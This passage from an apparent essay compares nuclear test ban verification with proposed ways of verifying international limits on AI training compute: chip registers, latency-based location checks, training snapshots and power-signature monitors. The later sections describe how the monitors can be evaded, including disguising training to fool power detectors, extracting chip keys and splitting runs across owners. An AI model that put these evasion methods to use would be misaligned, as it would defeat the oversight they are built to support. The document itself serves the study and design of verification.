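In November 1996 the signatories created a Preparatory Commission, open to every state that signs the treaty, to build the verification system without waiting for the last ratification. The Commission took over the third trial of the Group of Scientific Experts and received the authority to build the stations, run them provisionally and charge its members for the cost. The network therefore operates, and signatories receive its data, although the treaty is not in force. The Commission has also held inspection exercises, but it cannot send inspectors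 to a real event.

North Korea's nuclear tests are the best evidence of how well the network performs. The first, in October 2006, had a yield of less than 1 kt. Tibor Tóth, who then headed the Commission's secretariat, reports in Johnson's book that about 20 seismic and radionuclide stations detected it, although only 60 percent of the system was complete. By 2013, according to Corden, 280 of the 321 stations were installed. The seismic stations readily recorded all five of North Korea's later tests, the last and largest in September 2017.

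The radioactive evidence was less consistent. In 2006 a station in northern Canada detected xenon about two weeks after the explosion. The network found none after the larger test of 2009. In 2013 a station in Japan detected xenon almost eight weeks after that year's test. A well-sealed test can leave analysts with only seismic evidence, and an inspection would be most useful in that case.

These were also fairly easy cases. North Korea announced its tests, used a single site and had no wish to hide them. The record shows that the network can reliably detect and locate explosions of around 1 kt in that region. It is weaker evidence that the network would detect a state testing in a cavity or at a yield of a few kilograms.

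The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (August 2026) reported that funding difficulties threatened the monitoring work.

### Accusations about very small tests

In 2019 the United States alleged that Russia, and possibly China, had carried out very small supercritical tests. On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered officials to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that he addressed the order to the Department of War, which does not test warheads, and that some people thought he meant missile tests. Later statements by senior officials did not settle the question. Soon afterwards the United States cast the only vote against the General Assembly's resolution supporting the treaty, according to the European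 Leadership Network's *Tried and tested* (2025).

The American government became more specific in February 2026, when it accused China of a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur test site in June 2020. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that Russia and China deny testing. Russia has made similar accusations against the United States. Daryl Kimball, who heads an American group that supports the treaty, said in October that data from the treaty's network and other civilian stations were inconclusive (Arms Control Association, *The CTBT at 30*, 2026). If the treaty were in force, any party could ask for an inspection of Lop Nur.

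 It would have had to do so in 2020, though, because most of the short-lived radioactive evidence would be gone by now.

The monitoring system would not miss a test of the size North Korea carried out, but the American accusations concern much smaller ones. The European Leadership Network therefore overstates the system's ability when it says the system ensures that no nuclear test will go undetected.

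On 30 September 2026, American scientists set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of low-yield nuclear tests, according to the NNSA (2026), the agency that maintains American warheads. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment with the alleged Chinese tests. The experiment may help analysts recognise a muffled explosion, but it will not help them determine the sign of α.

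Governments could also let each other's experts visit their test sites without waiting for the treaty. The Arms Control Association and other groups suggested this in 2005, but some states then dismissed it as premature. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the United States was pressing for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites with China. By then 188 states had signed the treaty, and Kimball said no state was openly violating it.

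De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues studied what visitors to a test site could measure. Fission leaves radioactive products in the steel vessel, and some of their gamma rays pass through its wall. The researchers simulated 66 million combinations of test and measurement, and trained software to estimate the yield from the relative strength of 82 pairs of gamma signals. For measurements made between a month and a year after a test, the estimates were off by 12.4 percent on average. The software classified yields as above or below one kilogram of TNT with more than 95 percent accuracy, even when the true yield was within about 100 grams of that limit.

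Nobody has tried the method on a real test, and the host would have to let inspectors bring a detector close to the vessel. The method also measures yield, while the ban is generally understood to prohibit any test explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction. Inspectors could therefore check a limit of one kilogram more easily than the present standard of zero, but governments would have to permit explosions that they have agreed to ban.

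## Tracking where AI chips are

The 1996 treaty's monitoring network has to cover the whole planet because a nuclear test could happen almost anywhere. Monitoring of AI computing could begin with tracking chips. A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, so a government that knew where all of them were would know where such a run could take place.

MIRI's *Summary* of a 2024 paper by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart recommends tracking chips rather than the data centres that house them, because many data centres never train AI and the supply chain for advanced chips has few links to secure. MIRI, a research institute, expects powerful AI to kill everyone if developers build it under present conditions, and wants verification methods ready in case governments agree to stop.

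### What an inventory would need

Inspectors would record a serial number for every finished chip at the factory. They could check the total against the number of silicon discs that enter the plant, since each disc yields at most a known number of chips. The plant would have to account for the faulty ones. Sellers would register each chip's buyer and destination, and owners would register every later sale or move. Inspectors would then visit data centres and compare the chips in the racks with the register. Between visits, the parties would need a technical way to confirm that the chips had not moved.

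The number of chips ever made should equal the number at registered sites, in storage, in transit or destroyed. A shortfall would resemble an unidentified seismic event, in that it might have an innocent cause, such as a clerical error, and somebody would have to decide when it justified an inspection. Even a small shortfall could matter. If one percent of a million registered chips went missing, those ten thousand chips could be enough for a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about a month. Governments would have to decide how large a shortfall they could accept, as they did with small nuclear explosions.

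MIRI thinks inspectors could begin almost immediately with existing technology if governments let them in. They could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a data centre has registered 10,000 chips and 100 of them are missing. An inspector who picks 200 chips at random from the register and asks to see them has about an 87 percent chance (1 − 0.99^200) of picking at least one missing chip. The odds are this good because the inspector works from a list, whereas the inspectors proposed in 1963 would have had to search up to 500 square kilometres for a pocket of debris.

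An inventory would be least reliable at the start, because companies have already sold many chips that no international register covers. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, acknowledged to senators in December 2026 that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Counting chips at the factory works best while there are few factories, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) warns that the period in which this concentration makes hardware controls feasible is getting shorter. China is building its own chip industry, and inspectors could count its output only with China's consent.

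### Location from the delay of a reply

Location verification means obtaining technical evidence of where a chip is. In one common proposal, a server at a known place sends the chip a message over the internet and times the reply. Light in a glass fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has spent on average no more than 5 milliseconds travelling each way, and the chip can be no farther from the server than

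5 ms × 200 km/ms = 1,000 km

The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables take detours and the chip needs time to prepare its answer. Each millisecond of such delay adds 100 kilometres to the bound. Radio signals travel through air about 50% faster than light travels through fibre, so an analyst who could not rule out a radio link would have to raise the bound to 1,500 kilometres.

Suppose the server is in Singapore and the owner has declared that the chip is there too. A reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. This rules out the Chinese island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres away, and the mainland beyond it, but the chip could still be in Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta. A reply after 25 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 2,500 kilometres, so it could be in China.

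Using more servers narrows the area. If two servers 1,600 kilometres apart both receive replies within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be where their circles overlap. The overlap is about 400 kilometres wide and 1,200 kilometres long, roughly a tenth of the area of either circle.

Regional differences in the speed of seismic waves misled the analysts of the Gnome explosion, but no signal from a chip can travel faster than light, wherever the chip is. A slow cable or a busy network can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is near, while a slow reply could come from a chip at any distance.

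Even a precise location would not show who was using the chip over the internet or what it was computing. The method also finds only chips that respond. If one percent of 100,000 chips were offline for repair on a given day, 1,000 would fail to respond for legitimate reasons. The parties would need a rule for how long a chip could go without responding before its owner had to explain why.

The bound also depends on the secrecy of a private key stored on the chip, a long number that the chip uses to sign messages. The server sends a fresh random number each time, so nobody can prepare the signed reply in advance, and it checks the signature with a matching public key. This is a form of attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by the hardware, in this case about its identity. It proves only that something holding the key answered within 10 milliseconds. If somebody has copied the key,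 another device near the server could have answered, and the chip could be anywhere.

MIRI warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the key from current chips. Ansari argues that hardware for AI agreements does not have to be impossible to break into, as long as tampering can be detected afterwards, and compares this standard with International Atomic Energy Agency inspections. Someone would still have to examine the hardware for signs of tampering, so remote checks could make visits less frequent but not replace them.

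### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025 Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act, a US bill to keep exported AI chips from reaching countries such as China. Exporters would have to adopt a "chip security mechanism". Possible mechanisms include on-site audits, location trackers and legal attestations (a company's formal statements about its chips, without any cryptography), according to the Congressional Budget Office (2026). The strictest option would require a chip to signal its location when it comes online, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

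These options would produce very different evidence. A signed reply gives a physical bound on a chip's location that analysts can check remotely. An audit shows directly which chips are present, but only on the day of the visit. The reliability of a company's statement depends on the company's honesty and its fear of prosecution. The Commerce Department would choose among these options, so the law might never require a location signal.

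The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. In a blog post that quotes the revised bill, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that it calls only for "periodic" audits, because owners who know the date of an audit can prepare for it. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also found that the deadline for basic mechanisms had grown from 180 days to a year, and that better ones might not become compulsory for about four years. The bill allows but does not require the Commerce Department to record the location and end user of every exported chip. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory, partly because it could later help verify a treaty.

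On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that the Chip Security Act is one of three such bills and that Scott's approval was the last one needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than 50 years, so the act will probably become law, but congressional leaders had not yet released the final text.

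### A dispute over feasibility

The chip industry opposed the bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (March 2026) rejected blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". It also called the proposed features costly, although the Congressional Budget Office later estimated that the cost to companies would be below the threshold federal law sets for such mandates. In a letter to Congress, CCIA and other trade associations asked that industry specialists and NIST, the government's standards institute, first evaluate the technology together.

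Supporters replied that much of the technology exists. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters in 2025 that much of it was already built into Nvidia's products, and independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* repeats two sources' claim that Google's parent company, Alphabet, tracks its own AI chips in a similar way. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, points to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 chips and quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop".

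Foster went further in an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 12 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), he said that Nvidia's representatives "never put anything in writing" but reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia, a member of the Semiconductor Industry Association, did not respond when the magazine asked whether his account was right. Foster is a cosponsor of the bill and the only source for the conversation, so his account would be weak evidence by itself. The prototypes and Nvidia's earlier statement make it more credible.

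The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Engineers can evidently measure how long a reply from an existing chip takes to arrive. It is much less certain that the key inside the chip would stay secret if a state with a good laboratory tried to extract it. Tracking could therefore hinder an ordinary smuggler and still be inadequate for an agreement between rival powers.

The experts have an interest in the answer, as they did at the 1959 seismic talks. The company that knows most about the hardware would bear much of the burden of a mandate. Some supporters have money at stake too. NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* describes a letter in which six companies backed the bill because they expected more sales and faster export approvals.

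The trade associations also want validation at "global deployment scale" before any mandate, but the CAIS Action Fund objects that nobody can validate a technology at that scale without first deploying it. The Group of Scientific Experts worked around a similar problem by holding limited trials before there was a treaty. A trial on a few thousand chips, with outside engineers paid to try to defeat the safeguards, would give Congress better evidence than more statements from either side.

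### Nvidia's tool and the export rule

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Customers use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls. The software already covered more than 100,000 chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it assesses location from server data and communication delays. Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026) notes that Nvidia had previously opposed tighter controls. At the time of the announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was about to answer questions in Congress about chips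 that had reached China.

The new requirement makes it harder to call location checks infeasible, at least for customers who want to comply. It offers less protection against smuggling, because buyers of smuggled chips have no reason to install the software. Investigators would notice those chips only by comparing the chips that report with those Nvidia has sold. Nvidia also says it will continue to visit customers' sites after delivery.

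Two weeks earlier, on 16 November, the Commerce Department had issued a rule about who uses chips, which location checks cannot establish. A chip can be in Malaysia, where its licence allows, while a company in China uses it over the internet. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that data centres and exporters must now find out whether anyone in a country under an American arms embargo owns or controls their customers. The embargo list has more than 20 countries, including China. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with sales in progress have 90 days to obtain them.

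In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia said that honest customers who had already passed screening now faced another layer of checks. He feared the rule could end up "vilifying an entire region".

### Who owns the sensor and who reads the data

The bill, the rule and Nvidia's requirement all serve US export controls. The United States alone decides which chips to track and judges the results, and China has agreed to none of it. The committee's version of the bill covers chips in foreign countries but not those in American data centres. A mutual limit would also require counting the chips in American data centres and giving other governments a way to check that count.

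The sealed seismic stations discussed in 1962 and 1963, the "black boxes", were also devices that one government had to trust on another's territory.

| Arrangement | Who supplies the sensor | Who reads the data |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed stations, American proposal of 1963 | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, to agreed specifications | Foreign and international staff collect the sealed recordings, and the host sends copies |
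| Stations under the 1996 treaty | The host country owns and operates them under the treaty organisation's authority | Every member state |
| Fleet Intelligence | Nvidia, for chips that its customers own | The customer, and the US government in audits |

A seismometer is separate from the bomb, so the host and the foreign inspectors can both examine it without learning how the weapon works. An AI chip that reports its own location is both the sensor and the thing being controlled, so foreign buyers would have to trust that an American company had put nothing else into it. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that a tracking mandate would make American technology look like a tool of the US government. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that a draft of the bill forbids mechanisms that create exploitable weaknesses,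 but says the bill could still damage foreign trust. Foster's next bill could add to these worries, because he wants chips to work only after a check confirms that they have a valid licence.

Rival governments could reduce the problem by designing the tracking hardware together, as the three nuclear powers would have done with the sealed stations, and by letting each side's engineers examine it. They would also have to agree on how much the location data may reveal. Khrushchev feared that inspectors wanted to find his missiles, and a full register of chips could raise a similar fear, because it would include the addresses of military computing centres. Timing a chip's reply to a signal can show that it is in the right part of the world without revealing which building it is in, but inspectors who want to count the chips need the address.

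## Checking how AI chips are used

A register of chips can show that a data centre holds 1,000 of them, but not what they are computing. The same chips can train a forbidden model or a permitted one, run a chatbot or simulate the climate. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes computing power as much more dual-use than the fissile material that nuclear inspectors track. A power meter can show that a data centre is busy, but identifying the work is much harder.

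Suppose an agreement forbids training runs of 10^24 FLOP. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second, 1,000 chips need

10^24 / (1,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds

or about 29 days. Ten thousand chips need about three days, and 100,000 chips about seven hours. However the developer arranges it, the run takes about 29,000 chip-days, where a chip-day is one chip working for a day. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 3 million chip-days available in a 30-day month, so the forbidden run would use just under 1 percent of its capacity. Inspectors who could account for 95 percent of the site's work could not rule out five such runs in the remainder.

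### Snapshots of a training run

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a language model, proposed a way to check training after it has happened, and later designs build on it. During training, each chip holds part of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. At random moments, perhaps once every ten days, software built into the chip would copy those weights and record a hash of the copy. A hash is a short string of digits computed from the data so that nobody can find other data with the same hash. The owner would keep the copy and a transcript of the run, including the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.

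Inspectors would later pick chips at random, read the hashes and ask the owner for the matching transcripts. Two different training runs are extremely unlikely to produce the same millions of weights, so if the owner supplied a false transcript, the weights should fail to match when somebody repeated part of the training. Repeating all of it would take as much computation as the original run. Even with a true transcript, the repeated training would give slightly different numbers, so inspectors would have to decide how large a difference to accept.

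The cost of this system depends on the threshold. For a 90 percent chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end, Shavit's formula comes to approximately

chips to inspect per year = 2.4 × C / k

where C is the number of chips in the world and k is the number that could complete the run in one year. The 2.4 is the natural logarithm of 10, which comes from the 90 percent target, divided by 0.95, the chance that a busy chip saves at least one snapshot in 30 days. The table gives Shavit's results for 10 million chips as fast as Nvidia's H100. The last column uses his assumption that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year.

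| Size of the run | Chips inspected a year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 2,430,000 | 2,430 |
| 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 299,000 | 299 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 77,200 | 77 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 6,020 | 6 |

By the same formula, a threshold of 10^24 FLOP would require about 760 inspectors. As with the control posts of 1958, a government that chooses a threshold also chooses the size of the verification system, so it should not leave the choice to engineers.

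Shavit estimated that with chips three times as fast as the H100, verifying a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. But the number of inspections rises with the number of chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023, so an assumed world stock of 10 million is probably already too low.

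The guarantee also applies only to runs at least twice as large as the threshold, because a snapshot taken before a run crosses the threshold is not evidence of a violation. Many older chips lack the necessary security features. Shavit knew of no simple way for a chip to distinguish training from other scientific computing, so owners would have to exempt some chips from logging. Inspectors could then confirm only that no forbidden run took place on the chips the owner had let them monitor.

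### Six layers of evidence

Baker, Kulp and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, divided the problem into four questions. Did the owner describe the declared work truthfully? Does that work obey the rules? Are known data centres also doing undeclared work? Are there hidden data centres? A cheater would exploit whichever question the inspectors were worst at answering. They might build an undeclared site, or split a run among several owners so that each part looked small. To catch split runs, Shavit proposed sampling all the world's chips as if they had a single owner.

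Baker and colleagues then describe six layers of verification. Each is meant to be enough on its own to answer all four questions, so that the system would still work if one layer failed.

**Security features in the chips.** An AI chip could sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model, a form of attestation. The chip would need secure boot, which lets it start only with approved system software. Another feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed test on secret data and see only the result. These features give inspectors the most direct view of the work, but inspectors have to trust a chip that the suspected party operates and that a rival country may have designed or made. Nvidia and other companies already sell chips with versions of these features, and the UK AI Security Institute has used some of them in a trial of confidential model testing.

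Their security record is mixed. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities became known in 2024 in technologies of this kind made by Intel and its competitor AMD. Designers often cannot fix a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Ansari rated the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most, such as on-chip FLOP counters and cryptographic proof of training, were among the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips.

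**Network taps** are separate devices that would record a random sample of the data that chips exchange, which analysts would compare with the declared work. Owners would worry that a tap could be used to steal or sabotage their models, and inspectors would worry that the owner had altered the tap. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides vet one simple, public design, take apart a random sample of the taps and keep the taps off the internet. Engineers could add some versions to existing data centres, but the strongest versions need new hardware next to the chips. Researchers still have to show that such records can prove a data centre did only the declared work.

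**Physical sensors.** Sensors outside the chips would measure power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals. Inspectors would rerun random parts of the declared work on separate computers, then check whether all the declared work accounted for the activity the sensors measured. Both sides would have to trust these computers. Baker and colleagues propose a small data centre where the inspecting side supplies and guards the machines while the chips' owner controls what information leaves the building. The sensors are fairly simple, but governments would have to build these shared data centres, and researchers would need better ways to detect faked results.

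**Whistleblowers.** A large training run involves many people, and some of them might report a violation if a programme protected and rewarded them. Such a programme needs no new technology, but its success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are, which an outside government can hardly measure.

Inspectors could interview staff separately and look for inconsistencies. Governments could also start this quickly, but staff who were in on a violation might lie successfully if they were well prepared. Baker and colleagues say better lie detection might help, but warn that governments could abuse it.

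**National intelligence.** Governments already use informants, intercepted communications and hacking against each other, and need no agreement to do so. But they may be unable to share their evidence without exposing its source, so third parties would find it hard to check an accusation.

Network taps and physical sensors both need trusted computers to analyse their data, so a flaw in those computers could defeat both. They are therefore less independent of each other than Baker and colleagues suggest in calling the six layers largely independent. The three layers that rely on people could begin much sooner, but nobody can yet quantify their chance of catching a violation.

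The layers are also meant for work that uses thousands of chips for several months. The 10^24 FLOP run in the example falls below that scale because it needs 1,000 chips for one month.

### What inspectors could do without new technology

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is MIRI's full report on verification. Scher and Thiergart assume that a well-funded government will try to defeat the checks, and they expect most of the technical methods to need years of research. They argue that governments can often make up for this by giving inspectors more access. For example, inspectors could install cameras in data centres instead of relying on remote location checks.

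Access could also help inspectors check what chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart are especially hopeful about limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast internal connections but only a very slow one to the outside. The group could still run a model that answers questions in text, since text requires sending little data, but it could not efficiently share a large training run with other groups. Inspectors would have to see and monitor the cables, but would not need to read any of the owner's code.

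For example, groups that jointly trained a model with 100 billion two-byte weights would have to repeatedly exchange updates of up to 200 gigabytes. At one megabyte a second, each exchange would take more than two days, while the same connection could carry over 100,000 words of text a second. However, researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication, so governments would have to revise the limit. The arrangement would also prevent otherwise permitted training runs that needed more than one group. Inspectors might have to visit fairly small data centres too, because a cheater could combine many of them.

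Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could reliably classify work from power use alone if a government was trying to deceive them. Temporary access to the owner's code would help, because inspectors could then record what permitted work looks like on the actual chips. Even with more access, inspectors would still need a data centre that both sides trust to repeat declared work, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

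They also thought engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Seventeen months later, Ansari still classified such processors as needing research and development.

### Recognising training by its electricity use

Several research groups tested monitoring methods on real chips in 2026. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a coil around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and measured the current about 10 million times a second. Their 930 five-second recordings covered 17 publicly available language models, each in both training and inference (running a finished model to produce answers), and 25 tasks unrelated to AI.

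Their software reduced each recording to 30 numbers, most of which described how strongly the current fluctuated at different frequencies. It then classified the work as AI or not and, if it was AI, as training or inference. It was right 97 percent of the time on models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was that the chip drew less current while updating the model's weights than during the rest of the training cycle, probably because the speed of the chip's memory limits this step.

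If it ran continuously with a 3 percent error rate, the software would mislabel about 500 of the 17,280 five-second periods in a day for each chip. Analysts could reduce the errors by combining many recordings, unless the same kind of work was mislabeled every time.

Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. They tested the software on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It detected at least 99 percent of the training for three of the disguises and 48 to 88 percent for the hardest one. An additional rule raised the rate for the hardest disguise to at least 98 percent. In the models the researchers timed, the disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

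The inference recordings include the stage in which a model reads a prompt, but not the stage in which it writes its answer word by word. The 97 percent figure therefore does not measure how well the software would recognise much of the ordinary work of a commercial data centre, such as running chatbots.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used measurements that chips report once a second, such as power, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari collected 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, some with up to eight chips together. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the other work. When they tested it on a type of chip missing from its training data, it was right at least 99.4 percent of the time on undisguised work.

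They then spent five rounds improving the disguises and the software in turn. In the last round, the person designing the disguise could study the previous version of the software. The improved version caught 43 to 87 percent of disguised training when the disguise was new to it. All these results assume honest measurements, but an owner who controls the reporting software could send false numbers. The method therefore needs tamper-resistant hardware that does not yet exist in a form rivals would trust. The coil that Gargiulo and Kulp used avoids this problem because the inspectors own it, but somebody has to install and guard it.

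### Comparing a chip with its declared work

Software that looks for training has to learn from examples of training, so it may miss training disguised in a new way. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead looked for departures from declared work. Inspectors record the chip's supply current while it does the work its owner has declared, and the monitor raises an alarm whenever the current later looks different. This resembles the temporary access that Scher and Thiergart recommended.

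Kimpson recorded the electrical current of one H200 chip for 23.4 hours. On the test day, he hid short episodes of training within declared inference, and the monitor caught all 188 episodes he scored, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was active for only about half an hour of that time. With so little data on inference, the result is compatible even with a true rate of six false alarms an hour.

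This uncertainty matters because there are so many chips. If every chip in a 1,000-chip data centre had its own monitor and each monitor produced one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive more than 100 false alarms an hour. An alarm means only that the work differs from the declaration. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which leads to questions rather than an immediate accusation. Kimpson tested only one small model. A company that served many models under changing demand would have to let inspectors record every kind of work.

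The monitor can also fail without anyone noticing. If the recordings of permitted work contain some training, the monitor may learn to accept training. Inspectors therefore have to watch the recording sessions and occasionally run some known training to see whether the alarm goes off. Even this test can give false confidence if the known training is easier to recognise than hidden training.

The evidence for monitoring AI chips is broader than the evidence behind the 1958 estimates, which came from a single explosion, but Kimpson and Gargiulo and Kulp each used one H200, hosted by the same company. Nobody in these experiments monitored thousands of chips training one model. Researchers can collect the missing data much more easily than seismologists could, because companies train large models all the time and could let researchers attach meters.

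### How much a power meter could miss

Inspectors might prefer to measure how much computation took place and compare it with the owner's declaration. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, examined how well a power meter could do this. The energy a chip uses is

E = r₁D + r₂H + E₀

where D is the number of declared operations, H the number of hidden ones, r₁ and r₂ the energy per operation of each, and E₀ the energy for everything else, such as cooling. The meter shows only E. On Nvidia's A100 chip, the energy per operation varied about 25-fold with the type of arithmetic and the data. Even when the type was fixed, it varied by a factor of two. A given total is therefore consistent with many different amounts of hidden work.

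In the worst case, they could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity in the declared type of arithmetic. (The figure can exceed 1 because some types run faster than others.) This is an upper limit that a real cheater might not reach, but they constructed a case that hid 0.41 of that capacity. When inspectors could repeat the declared work and the owner accepted the strictest conditions, the limit fell to 0.059.

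If 0.059 also held for a whole data centre, the value of the check would depend heavily on the site's size. At a site with 1,000 chips, hidden work could equal the output of 59 chips, which would take about 16 months to finish the 10^24 FLOP run. At a site with 100,000 chips, it could equal the output of 5,900 chips, enough to finish the run in five days. A power meter combined with repeated work could therefore help verify a limit on very large runs, but not a limit of 10^24 FLOP at the largest sites.

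The same researchers had more success with the timing of power use. When many chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so the whole site's power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that follows this rhythm even when its speed changes. In simulations, the software detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training in five-minute recordings, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. It needed only two power readings a second.

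The researchers tried eight ways of disguising training, and only one could hide a large share of it. At its most effective, that method hid the training in 73 percent of the five-minute recordings. But a real run lasts for weeks, and the software caught 87 percent of these runs within a day. More time would mostly not have helped with the other 13 percent, because the software hardly ever detected anything in their recordings.

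This disguise also increased the computation needed for training. In a small experiment, the most effective version needed 93 percent more to produce an equally good model, or 81 percent more after the researchers tuned the settings. Another version, which hid less, needed 267 percent more. At the 93 percent rate, the 29-day run in the example would take 56 days, giving inspectors, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies almost twice as long to notice it.

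The first calculations on decoupling came with no test of how hard it would be in practice. Here the researchers estimated the difficulty of evasion in the same paper that described it, which gives governments a much better basis for deciding whether the risk is acceptable. But their estimate comes from simulated power recordings and a model with 30 million weights on a single chip. Evasion could be much harder or easier with a model thousands of times larger. Baker and Kulp, who helped design the six layers, also worked on the experiments, Baker on both power studies and Kulp on the coil experiment. Tests by people who had no part in the design would therefore be especially useful.

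### What a check gives away

An owner who agrees to monitoring wants inspectors to learn only whether the work is permitted. Rahman and Tajdari argue that their method protects privacy because measurements of power, temperature and memory use do not contain the model or its data. They did not test this claim by trying to extract secrets from the measurements.

A sensor precise enough to detect a disguised workload might also reveal trade or military secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp list earlier experiments in which researchers used physical signals from chips to reconstruct a model's structure and even its weights. Others recovered users' text from the way a model distributed its work internally.

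Inspectors may not need such precise sensors. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced their recordings from about 10 million readings a second to 38,000, the accuracy on undisguised work fell only from 96.6 to 94.6 percent. In simulations, the method for whole data centres needs just two readings a second. Slower recordings presumably reveal less about the model, but these experiments did not measure how much less. Researchers could find out by asking a second team to recover as much as it can about the models from the same recordings, at progressively lower sampling rates.

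## Expert groups and inspection bodies proposed for AI

A research team can test a power meter on its own, but no government has to accept the result. For the test ban, governments had to appoint experts, lend their seismic stations and agree on who would see the data. In 2025 and 2026 several authors proposed similar arrangements for AI, but governments have agreed to much less.

### What governments have agreed

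President Xi Jinping made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026. A few days earlier, American and Chinese officials had discussed AI during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). During the visit, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They also agreed to create a communication channel for AI-related incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they will also speed up work on military crisis communications.

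The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but it uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passage each government published, and the two are almost identical apart from the name of the talks. Neither passage mentions a limit on training or a way to check one. Either government could use the talks to ask about a worrying event, but the published wording does not oblige the other to answer.

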